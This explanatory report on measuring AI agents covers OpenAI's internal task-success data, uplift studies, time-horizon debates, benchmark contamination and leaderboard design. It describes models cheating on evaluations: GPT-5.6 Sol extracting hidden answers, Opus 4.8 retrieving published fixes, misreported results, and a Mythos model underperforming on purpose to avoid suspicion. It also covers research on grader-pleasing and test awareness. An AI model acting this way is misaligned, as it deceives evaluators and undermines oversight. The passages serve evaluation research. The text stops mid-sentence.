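OpenAI tracks how often agents finish the tasks its researchers give them in their daily work. Between March and October 2026, the share that agents completed without human intervention rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. These figures come from The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's November 18 report, *Research acceleration* (2026).

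The average doesn't show how widely agents' success varies by task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models).

OpenAI's earlier *Research acceleration* report (2026), from September, explained how the company measured success. An "agentic classifier", an AI agent that sorts records of work, decided whether each task had succeeded. Task lengths were estimates of how long a person would need, whereas METR has measured times for many of its tasks. OpenAI also left out every task whose outcome was uncertain. If the November figures use the same method, which seems likely, they have the same weaknesses.

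Leaving out uncertain outcomes can change the measured success rate a great deal. If 40 out of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are uncertain, the published rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. The uncertain tasks are probably not typical, because tasks that call for judgement are harder to classify. The published rate may therefore mostly reflect tasks that are easier to check.

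Between March and October, researchers also changed which tasks they delegated. If there were only two kinds of task, and agents succeeded at 79% of the first and 25% of the second throughout, researchers who delegated only the second kind would see a success rate of 25%. If they later chose the first kind 39% of the time, the rate would rise to 46% without any improvement in the agents.

To separate the two effects, let $w_c$ be the share of delegated tasks in category $c$ and $s_c$ the success rate in that category. The change from March to October is then

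$$\sum_c w_c^{\text{Mar}}\left(s_c^{\text{Oct}}-s_c^{\text{Mar}}\right) + \sum_c \left(w_c^{\text{Oct}}-w_c^{\text{Mar}}\right)s_c^{\text{Oct}}$$

where the first sum is the improvement on March's mix of tasks and the second comes from the new mix. Even this can't correct for everything, because a researcher can learn which tasks within a category an agent handles well.

The change in delegation could also have hidden some progress. OpenAI's September report found that researchers gave agents longer and higher-level tasks over time. Sorting tasks by length corrects for part of this change, but a three-hour task in October may still be harder than a three-hour task in March. A doubling from 23% to 46% would be hard to explain by better choices about what to delegate alone, especially since models improved on so many fixed benchmarks in the same months. It is unclear how much each cause contributed.

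People still help the agents a lot. In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. In the same report, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with a 35% success rate on much shorter tasks, since an intern can ask for help and doesn't have to succeed every time.

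OpenAI's other measures mostly show how much its staff use agents. In October, agents worked an average of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day, and the median researcher's use would have cost $2,400 a day at list prices. These figures don't measure the quality of the work. In interviews, researchers complained about the agents' research judgement and "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

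### Comparing people who use different models

A company might care more about how much AI speeds up its staff than about what an agent can finish alone. To measure this, researchers can let people use AI on randomly chosen tasks and forbid it on the rest. METR did this with experienced open-source developers in early 2025 and found that AI tools made them about 20% slower. It began a second experiment that August with more developers and newer tools.

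*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why the second experiment gave unreliable results. More and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. The people who gain most from AI have the strongest reason to stay away, so the experiment probably underestimated the speed-up. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who signed up. Some developers ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

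METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids the first problem by giving everyone AI. METR randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active human time to make the same fine-tuning script (a program that gives an existing model further training) run faster. People working with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people working with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

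The 1.8 figure compares two models, so it doesn't measure how much faster either group was than people working without AI. It also counts only the hours when a person was active, so an agent could run for much longer in the background without changing the figure. The pilot is good evidence that the newer model helps people more on a research task whose result is easy to check, in this case the speed of a script. It doesn't show whether the same is true where success is harder to define.

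The same two models appear in the Remote Labor Index, where the automation rate rose from 4.2% for Opus 4.6 to 15.8% for Fable 5. The number of projects an agent could do alone nearly quadrupled, while people in METR's pilot became 1.8 times as fast. This is only a loose comparison because the tasks and harnesses were different, but there is good reason to expect such a gap, since a person working with the older model already gets help on the parts it can do. The newer model speeds up only what is left, and the person still has to decide what to try and check the model's work.

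OpenAI asked 101 people how much agents were worth to them. The median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents, though the choice was hypothetical. If a team of six with agents is worth as much as a team of ten without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive.

### The argument over benchmark horizons

The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks time horizons give a badly misleading picture of what AI can do at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares them with internal data from OpenAI and Google. Naam finds that, at an 80% success rate, benchmark-based horizons for the companies' models are 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times the one inside Google. For *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid AI progress, the ratios are 111 and 114.

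Naam also estimates a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model available on September 1, 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks' need for results a program can grade, which favours clear-cut tasks over the messier ones common in everyday work. Naam does not accuse METR or the forecasters of dishonesty.

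The success rates that OpenAI published allow a rough check. Taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths of its two groups of tasks, and fitting METR's formula to the two rates, gives these horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon for October is close to Naam's 12 minutes, but it is very uncertain because the curve has to be extrapolated from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. The 50% horizon is much closer to the data. If GPT-6 Astra has a 50% horizon of one 40-hour week on METR's tasks, that is 18 times as long as the internal 50% horizon. METR's curve would then put its 80% horizon at about eight hours, which is 29 times as long as the internal 80% horizon.

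The choice of success rate matters even more when estimating the speed of progress. Naam argues that the internal horizon has grown far more slowly than forecasts imply, which fits the 80% row of the table. But the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, which is slower than the 3.9-fold growth that METR's recent doubling time would predict, though not dramatically.

Naam's addendum lists three objections. One is that Naam infers the benchmark horizons in the comparison from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, rather than taking them from direct measurements. Because horizons grow exponentially, a small error in the index or in its assumed relationship to horizons becomes a large error in hours. The estimate of 26.7 hours is more than three times the eight hours calculated above for GPT-6 Astra. Unless the best model in September was well ahead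 of Astra, the inferred figure could account for part of the 133-fold gap. This problem affects the 33-fold gap less, because a horizon of about eight hours gives a similar ratio.

The hours may also not be comparable. METR's human times come from people who are new to a project, while OpenAI's researchers know their own code. If the classifier estimated how long someone who knows the code would need, a two-hour task at OpenAI might take one of METR's participants most of a day. The two horizons would then differ even if the agent were equally good at both kinds of work.

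Another objection is that some delegated tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault that lies in someone else's system, or to make an unworkable idea work. METR tries to remove such tasks from its benchmark, but a company's records will contain them. They lower the measured horizon most when the required success rate is high, because an agent can't reach 80% if more than a fifth of its tasks are impossible. If exactly a fifth of OpenAI's tasks were impossible at every length, the 80% horizon on the rest would be about 44 minutes instead of 16. The gap would shrink from 29-fold to 11-fold, which is still large.

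The remaining objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. The comparison provides little evidence about this because Anthropic has not released equally detailed data. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. But "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, so the 26% can't be compared with OpenAI's 46%.

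METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had much better access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to The Rundown AI, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before and thought AI assistance was probably the main reason. That estimate covers clearly defined tasks, so it doesn't settle whether the gains carry over to less defined ones.

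Naam is right that a benchmark horizon doesn't show how long a task people can safely delegate at work. The gap inside OpenAI is too large to be explained by impossible tasks alone, and the failures that Epoch and METR describe suggest that much of it is real. The exact ratios are unreliable, because plausible changes to the assumptions move them by a factor of three or more. The claim that real-world progress is much slower than forecast is even weaker. It relies on one success level over a few months, whereas the best agent's total on the Remote Labor Index rose from 6 acceptable projects to 99 in just over a year. A better test would have people who are new to OpenAI's code do a random sample of the delegated tasks by hand, so that both horizons measured human working time in the same way.

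## Leaked answers, cheating and models that recognise a test

Even on a clearly defined task with a working grader, an agent can score well without the ability the task is meant to measure. The answer may have been in its training data, or the agent may look it up during the run or satisfy the grader with a trick. A separate problem is that a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use.

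### How answers leak

Developers train models on text and code from the public web, where most benchmarks end up. Benchmark creators publish the tasks, other people copy them, and researchers discuss the solutions in papers and blog posts. Developers can remove exact copies before training, but a filter that looks for matching text will miss paraphrases and translations.

Some benchmarks therefore include a canary string in their files, a random sequence of characters that should appear nowhere else. Epoch AI notes that Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks, has one. Model developers can search their training data for the string and remove any file that contains it. A model that can recite the string has probably trained on the files, but one that can't may still have trained on the answers, because someone may have copied a task without the string.

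An agent with internet access can also find an answer during the run, even if the benchmark is newer than the model. NIST calls this solution contamination. In late 2025, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation searched the records of its earlier tests and found that GPT-5 and o3 had used published solutions to hacking puzzles. Agents had also found an answer accidentally left in a settings file. But successful cases were rare. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 solved two of 498 tasks by reading a newer version of the code.

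Later models did this far more often. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain, who writes for the coding company Cursor, used an AI auditor to review 731 attempts at SWE-Bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8. In 63% of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved the published fix instead of working it out. Jain then reran the benchmark with the projects' history removed and internet access limited to downloading software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

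Opus 4.8 could probably have fixed most of the bugs whose fixes it looked up. If the audited attempts are the ones behind the 87.1%, the model solved about 32% of the tasks on its own and another 55% by retrieving the fix. It still solved 73% with the leaks closed, so it must have solved about three-quarters of that second group without retrieving the fix. The drop from 87.1% to 73% may overstate the effect of the leaks, because the restricted agent also couldn't read online documentation.

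Comparisons between models were distorted more. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark, Opus 4.8 led Opus 4.6 by 15 points in the normal harness but by only 6 in the restricted one, so more than half of the apparent progress disappeared. Scores for GPT models generally fell less than those for the newest Claude models, so a benchmark with leaked answers can also favour one developer over another.

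### SWE-bench and SWE-bench-Live

Another way to look for contamination is to compare an old benchmark with a newer one of the same kind. In *Consistency as a Testable Property*, Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026) write that leading models solved about 77% of SWE-bench as of February 2026 but only 36% of SWE-bench-Live, which keeps adding new tasks. They offer this gap as evidence of possible contamination and of a lack of robustness.

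Contamination is unlikely to explain all 41 points. The two figures come from separate sources, so the models and harnesses may differ. The newer tasks may also be harder, for example because they require changes to more files, and some may be impossible. The 77% probably refers to the Verified subset, whose tasks engineers had screened by hand, which is difficult to keep doing for a benchmark that keeps growing. If about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench-Live were broken, as OpenAI estimated for SWE-Bench Pro, and no agent could pass a broken task, a model that solves 77% of sound tasks would score 54%. That would account for 23 of the 41 points without any contamination.

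A fairer comparison would run one model in one harness on tasks from just before and just after its training data ends. If people take equally long on both sets of tasks, a sudden drop in the model's score at that date would suggest that it had memorised earlier answers. Jain's experiment keeps difficulty constant by using the same tasks twice, but it can detect only answers that an agent looks up during the run.

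### Private, dated and refreshed tasks

The most direct remedy is to keep the tasks private. Cognition has not released the 132 tasks in FrontierCode 2.0, the latest version of its benchmark, which tests whether agents can write patches that maintainers would accept. But outsiders can't check private tasks for errors, and evaluators still have to send them to a developer's servers to test a closed model. Keeping tasks private also doesn't help much if the answers are public. FrontierCode's tasks come from real open-source projects, so an agent may find the original change online.

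Testers can also use questions newer than the model. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tested whether the model could exploit software flaws from the previous three months, because older flaws might have been in its training data. Astra still did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol, so its lead doesn't depend on remembering old flaws. LiveCodeBench takes new problems from programming contests as they appear, according to Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*. Such questions soon go out of date, and each new batch may be easier or harder than the last.

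A third approach is to maintain a public benchmark the way developers maintain software. Terminal-Bench's maintainers removed eight tasks for version 4.0, two of them because their solutions had become public. They also introduced version numbers that show what testers need to redo. Testers must run every agent again if the tasks or the agent's environment change, but they only need to regrade the saved work if the grader changes.

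### GPT-5.6 Sol under three scoring rules

Organisations distinguish contamination from reward hacking in different ways. NIST treats looking up an answer as contamination and tricking the grader as a separate problem, whereas Artificial Analysis calls both reward hacking. METR calls any run "cheating" if the model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids.

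In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to find out about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

| How cheating runs count | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
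|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

A made-up example shows how the same runs can produce such different results. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at tasks that take people 32 hours. It cheats in five attempts, and in the other five it succeeds twice and fails three times. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if the cheating runs are left out and 70% if they count as successes. METR's formula with a slope of $\beta = 0.6$ would give horizons of about 6, 20 and 85 hours.

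METR normally counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for a customer who wanted the work done properly. But this probably underestimates what the model could do if it couldn't cheat. In Cursor's experiment, Opus 4.8 solved most of the tasks once it could no longer look up the fixes, which suggests the same. Any cheating that METR missed would raise the estimate.

Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. Leaving them out may also bias the estimate upwards. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, found that models' attempts to recover answers were concentrated on the hardest problems. If Sol behaved similarly, many of the discarded runs would have been failures.

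If cheating counts as success, the model has too few failures on long tasks for a reliable estimate of its time horizon, as happened with Claude Opus 4.6. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. A horizon of 270 hours is therefore an extrapolation far beyond the length of the tasks.

METR endorsed none of the three figures because the result depended so heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. Sol's rank also depends on how cheating is handled. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. A result of 270 hours would have put it far ahead of both. METR relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, and concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing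 models. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

The problem extends beyond Sol. According to Metavert, METR judged in a May 2026 risk report that at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate.

### How leaderboards find and zero these runs

Evaluators now read the records of successful runs as well as checking the results. Terminal-Bench requires a full record of every passing attempt and has an AI agent review it. An attempt that involved reward hacking scores zero, though its submitters can challenge the decision. If the submitters themselves cheated, Terminal-Bench removes the whole entry. One company, for example, had stored encrypted solutions inside its agent.

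Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* describes checks for cheating that vary by benchmark. For FrontierCode, a program first searches the record of each attempt for forbidden actions. An attempt with a clear violation, such as using the reference solution, automatically scores zero. If a passing attempt shows weaker signs of cheating, such as downloading from a copy of the project, an LLM judge reviews it. For Terminal-Bench, an agent judge reads every passing attempt alongside the tests and the reference solution. Installing software and reading documentation are allowed. An agent that searches for the solution, finds nothing and then solves the task itself still gets credit.

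*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared ways of detecting reward hacking in programming tasks where such hacking was easy. An LLM judge was highly effective in clear cases. Extra tests hidden from the agent did little to improve detection.

Artificial Analysis publishes a reward-hacking rate for each agent on FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench. The rate is the share of all attempts that would have passed but scored zero after the integrity check. It leaves out failed attempts to cheat, which can be much more common. When Gui tested models where the answers could not leak, nearly every model still tried to recover them. A model that tries to cheat could therefore have a reward-hacking rate of zero on a benchmark that blocks its attempts.

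A cheating rate also depends on whether it is a share of passes or of all attempts. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found cheating in 37.1% of passes. The average pass rate was 41.5%, so cheated passes made up about 15% of all attempts. Without them, the pass rate would have been 26.1%. Telling the models not to cheat, listing forbidden behaviours and warning of automatic failure reduced their tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still produced cheated passes, and four cheated more under some of the instructions tested.

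The latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic seem far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, according to Cawley (2026) in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on a benchmark built to tempt agents into cheating, and Claude Opus 5.5 in about 30%. In some of the runs that the grader had marked as cheating, Fable had misreported the numbers in its own code, though these runs looked like false alarms until they were inspected more closely.

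In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that no leaderboard deserves trust without an audit trail, which would include the results of leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks.

### Whether training teaches models to please the grader

Reinforcement learning rewards whatever the grader accepts. A model trained this way could learn to do what its developers want, or to work out what the grader will accept and do that. The two are hard to tell apart because they lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

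In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether models follow the grader or the user by changing what the models believed each prefers. They generated thousands of fictional articles, memos and other documents. In one set, the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another, and in the other set these preferences are swapped. They trained one copy of a model on each set, then gave both copies the same tasks. If the model follows the grader, the two copies will write in different styles.

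The documents had to describe users as preferring the opposite of what the grader preferred, because otherwise a helpful model might assume that users like whatever the grader likes. The style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, didn't affect whether the code worked.

If $R_1$ is how often the model uses a style when the grader favours it, and $R_2$ is how often it does so when the grader favours the alternative, the measure is

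$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

A positive value means the model sides with the grader. Højmark and colleagues applied this measure to four versions of o3 that had no safety training, taken from different stages of one reinforcement learning run. The average over 14 coding evaluations rose during training whenever the grader was one of the two parties. It changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between users and OpenAI's leadership, or between either of them and fictional EU laws. So training had made the model more sensitive to the grader in particular, rather than to authority in general.

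They also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then could finish the task only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time after training on documents that said the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time after training on documents that said the grader rewards honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. By the formula above, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. The 87% is close to the late version's rate before it was trained on any of these documents, so the experiment mostly showed that this version becomes honest when trained on documents saying that the grader rewards honesty.

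Models known to have reward hacked gave similar results. Redwood Research had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b on coding tasks, where it learned to alter the tests. In one of the style comparisons, the trained version shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For a second model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

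The o3 results come from a single training run, and those versions had no safety training, so they don't show how the released o3 or later models behave. The tasks were mostly short, and the trend was weaker on some evaluations. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. The researchers checked the method on three models, each trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right party, but on three of four evaluations it wrongly suggested that the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader.

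The study is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model give more weight to its grader. It doesn't show how much this happens in current training, or how much of the effect safety training removes.

### Measuring whether a model recognises a test

The simplest way to detect whether a model recognises a test is to search its written reasoning for remarks about being tested. This misses any model that recognises a test without writing it down. Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can look for patterns associated with tests or graders. Højmark and colleagues cite such a monitor, which Anthropic used on Claude Opus 4.8. It found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never brought it up.

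Neither method shows whether recognising a test changes what the model does. To test that, researchers can change the model's internal activity or give it a clue. Anthropic changed the internal activity of Claude Fable 5. Højmark and colleagues report that suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports on safety tests, combines readings from inside the model with scores from a judge. An AI investigator examines each transcript from a behavioural audit, and the judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect awareness of a test to a specific choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures appear in a critique by cheema (2026),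 *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

The model may recognise tests more than 43% of the time, since awareness with no apparent effect gets a lower score. The judge may also be wrong that awareness shaped a choice. The main complaint from cheema is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, recognition changed the model's behaviour.

In a small experiment, peralice gave models an artificial task with an easy opportunity to cheat. Adding a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The experiment took only a couple of days and covered one task, and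 peralice calls it very tentative. The added line may also have worked as a hint to behave well.

### Why this matters more for behaviour than for ability

A model that solves a hard problem in a test has shown that it can solve it, whether or not it recognised the test. But recognising a test can still distort a measure of ability. In one of Jain's examples, an agent couldn't reproduce an old bug because the test computer had a newer version of the program. The agent concluded that someone had already fixed the bug and went looking for the fix. A model can also do worse on purpose. Højmark and colleagues describe a Claude Mythos model that had gained access to the correct answers but submitted an imperfect solution because a perfect score might look suspicious.

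Good behaviour in a test is much weaker evidence, because a model may behave well only when it thinks someone is checking. Suppose a model recognises a share $a$ of tests. If it cheats at a rate $r_1$ in those and $r_2$ in the others, the rate researchers observe is

$$a\,r_1 + (1-a)\,r_2$$

Fable 5.2's observed cheating rate was 34%. If it recognised 43% of the runs as tests without being told, and cheated in 7% of those, it would have cheated in about 54% of the rest, almost the same as for Fable 5.1. The 43% comes from a different set of tests, so this isn't an estimate of the real rate. But it shows that measured cheating can fall a lot with no change in how the model behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it.

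There is some evidence of this in Fable 5.2. It rarely cheated on most of the artificial tasks, but it exploited flaws in an ordinary Terminal-Bench task. From such cases, peralice suspects that the model misleads users and exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5.

Bad behaviour in a test is more informative than good behaviour, although an artificial situation may provoke behaviour that would be rare in real use. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm caused by misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

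METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because more dangerous tendencies would probably have been noticed too. METR would worry more about a future model that showed far fewer problems, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. It says ordinary testing before release can't rule this out, and that evaluators would need deep access to a developer's internal systems.

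## How leaderboards are built and why they change

Most people see benchmark results only after an organisation has combined them into a ranking. Leaked answers and faulty graders distort individual benchmarks, but even when every score is correct, the way the scores are combined can change the order of the models. Some leaderboards average the scores, some estimate a single underlying ability from them, and others ask people to vote for the better of two answers.

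### Averaging the scores

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a composite index, which means one number that combines scores from several benchmarks. Version 5.0, from October 2026, is a weighted average of nine evaluations in four categories, each worth 25%. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the weights:

| Category | Evaluation | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
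| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Business projects with many source files | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across simulated business apps | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source projects | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line tasks | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Research workflows | 15% |
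| | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Research-level physics | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Factual knowledge, and not guessing | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Difficult reasoning and knowledge questions | 10% |

AA-Briefcase produces a chess-style Elo rating instead of a percentage, so the rating has to be rescaled before it can be averaged with the other scores. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000, which turns Claude Sonnet 5.5's 1,812 into 65.6%. A lead of 100 rating points then adds 0.75 points to the index. Dividing by 1,000 would double that to 1.5, so the choice of divisor affects how much AA-Briefcase counts in the index, just as its weight does.

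When version 5.0 came out, Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by 58 to 57. Artificial Analysis (2026) also published their scores on individual evaluations, and three of these are enough to show how weights can reverse a ranking:

| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 46% | 42% |
| HLE-Diamond | 68% | 64% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 59% | 63% |
| Average, weighted 15 : 10 : 15 as in the index | 56.4% | 55.4% |
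| Average, weighted 20 : 20 : 60 | 58.2% | 59.0% |

Opus is 4 points ahead on two of the evaluations and 4 points behind on Terminal-Bench-Science. If Terminal-Bench-Science has a share $w$ of the weight, Opus's lead is

$$4(1-w) - 4w = 4(1-2w)$$

which turns negative once $w$ exceeds one half. On the full index, moving 12.5 percentage points of weight from FrontierCode to Terminal-Bench-Science would wipe out a one-point lead. A software company and a research institute could reasonably choose different weights and buy different models.

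The average also hides how much a model's performance varies between evaluations. Six models each led at least one of the nine evaluations. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, at 67%, but scored only 46 on the overall index.

### Estimating one ability

A simple average works only if every model has a score on every test. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this requirement by linking tests through the models they have in common. Suppose model A scores 80% on an easy test, model B scores 50% on a hard one, and model C scores 90% on the easy test and 40% on the hard one. C did better than A but worse than B, so B probably ranks above A, even though A has the higher percentage and the two never took the same test. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes how the ECI links 41 benchmarks in this way.

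Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compares the result to chess, where both players and puzzles can have ratings. Each model $m$ has a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The model's expected score is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope, $\alpha_b$, determines how fast scores rise around that point. Going from 20% to 80% takes $2\ln 4/\alpha_b$ points of capability. In an example from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, this is about 35 points on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, and about 13 points on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. ARC-AGI therefore separates models of similar capability better, but only within a narrow range.

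Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from benchmark scores alone. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, because a score of 99% shows that the model is well above the benchmark's difficulty but not how far above. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It reports every other model on the scale set by those two, with a 90% credible interval.

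Nobody sets the weights by hand, but the choice of benchmarks still affects the order. If Epoch AI added ten more coding tests, models that are unusually good at coding would rise. The formula also reduces each model's ability to a single number, and Epoch warns that a specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own field. Google DeepMind, whose models are on the list, funded the paper behind the index, and some of its researchers worked on the paper, but Epoch runs the index independently.

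### Voting between answers

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, has no answer key. A visitor types a request, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, the same formula that evaluators use for other pairwise comparisons. On the chess scale, a model with rating $R_i$ beats one with rating $R_j$ with probability

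$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_j-R_i)/400}}$$

A lead of 1 in the earlier version of the formula is about 174 points on this scale.

Small leads on Arena make little difference to a single user. In 2025, Google announced that a new version of Gemini 2.5 Pro had gained 24 points and led the leaderboard with 1,470. By the formula, people would prefer the new version to the old one in 53.4% of comparisons. It would take about 800 direct votes between the two to distinguish that from an even split with 95% confidence.

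Votes also measure which answers people prefer, and those aren't always the correct ones. Visitors may prefer a longer or better-formatted answer without checking its claims. Arena can estimate how much length and formatting influence votes and adjust the ratings accordingly, but it can't adjust for errors that voters don't notice.

Artificial Analysis uses a variant of the same model for part of AA-Briefcase. LLM judges cast the votes, and the calculation accounts for differences in their reliability.

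### "The Leaderboard Illusion"

In April 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena's practices favoured a few large companies. Arena let developers test unreleased models privately and publish only the result they liked. The researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta before it released Llama 4. They estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from Arena's comparisons, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. Companies can use that data to train models for the kinds of requests Arena's visitors make.

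Private testing can raise a rating even if no variant is better than the others. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good variants, and each rating has a standard error of 10 points. The highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average, almost as much as the gain Google announced. New votes after the release would gradually remove this error. But if Arena's voters do prefer some variants to others, a company that can pick the one they prefer keeps an advantage over a developer with only one private test.

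Arena replied that any developer could submit models for testing, and that submitting more of them isn't unfair to other developers. It also saw no sense in publishing scores for models the public can't use, and it disputed some of the study's figures. But it was open to the recommendation to show models to voters more evenly, and said it would create a new sampling method.

Arena had tightened its rules earlier that month, after Meta reached second place with an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick. That version was tuned for conversation and was not the one people could download. Publishing only the scores of released models prevents that kind of mix-up, but a company can still choose among many private variants, so readers would still need to know how many it tested.

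### Why a model's place moves

The most obvious reason leaderboards change is that competitors release new models. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis counted six labs with a model above 50 on its index, and six of the entries on its chart were at most eight days old. For most of the time since late 2022, only one or two labs at a time had been at the top.

A model's score can also change even if the model stays the same. Claude Fable 5 scored 64.9 on the index at its launch in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*. Within days, Artificial Analysis released version 4.1 of the index, and the model scored 60 on it. By September 1, after an update to the graders, its score was 62. Artificial Analysis used nine versions of the index in 2026, counting minor ones.

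Saturation was behind many of the changes. In January, version 4.0 dropped three tests that, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*, AI companies had long cited in their marketing:
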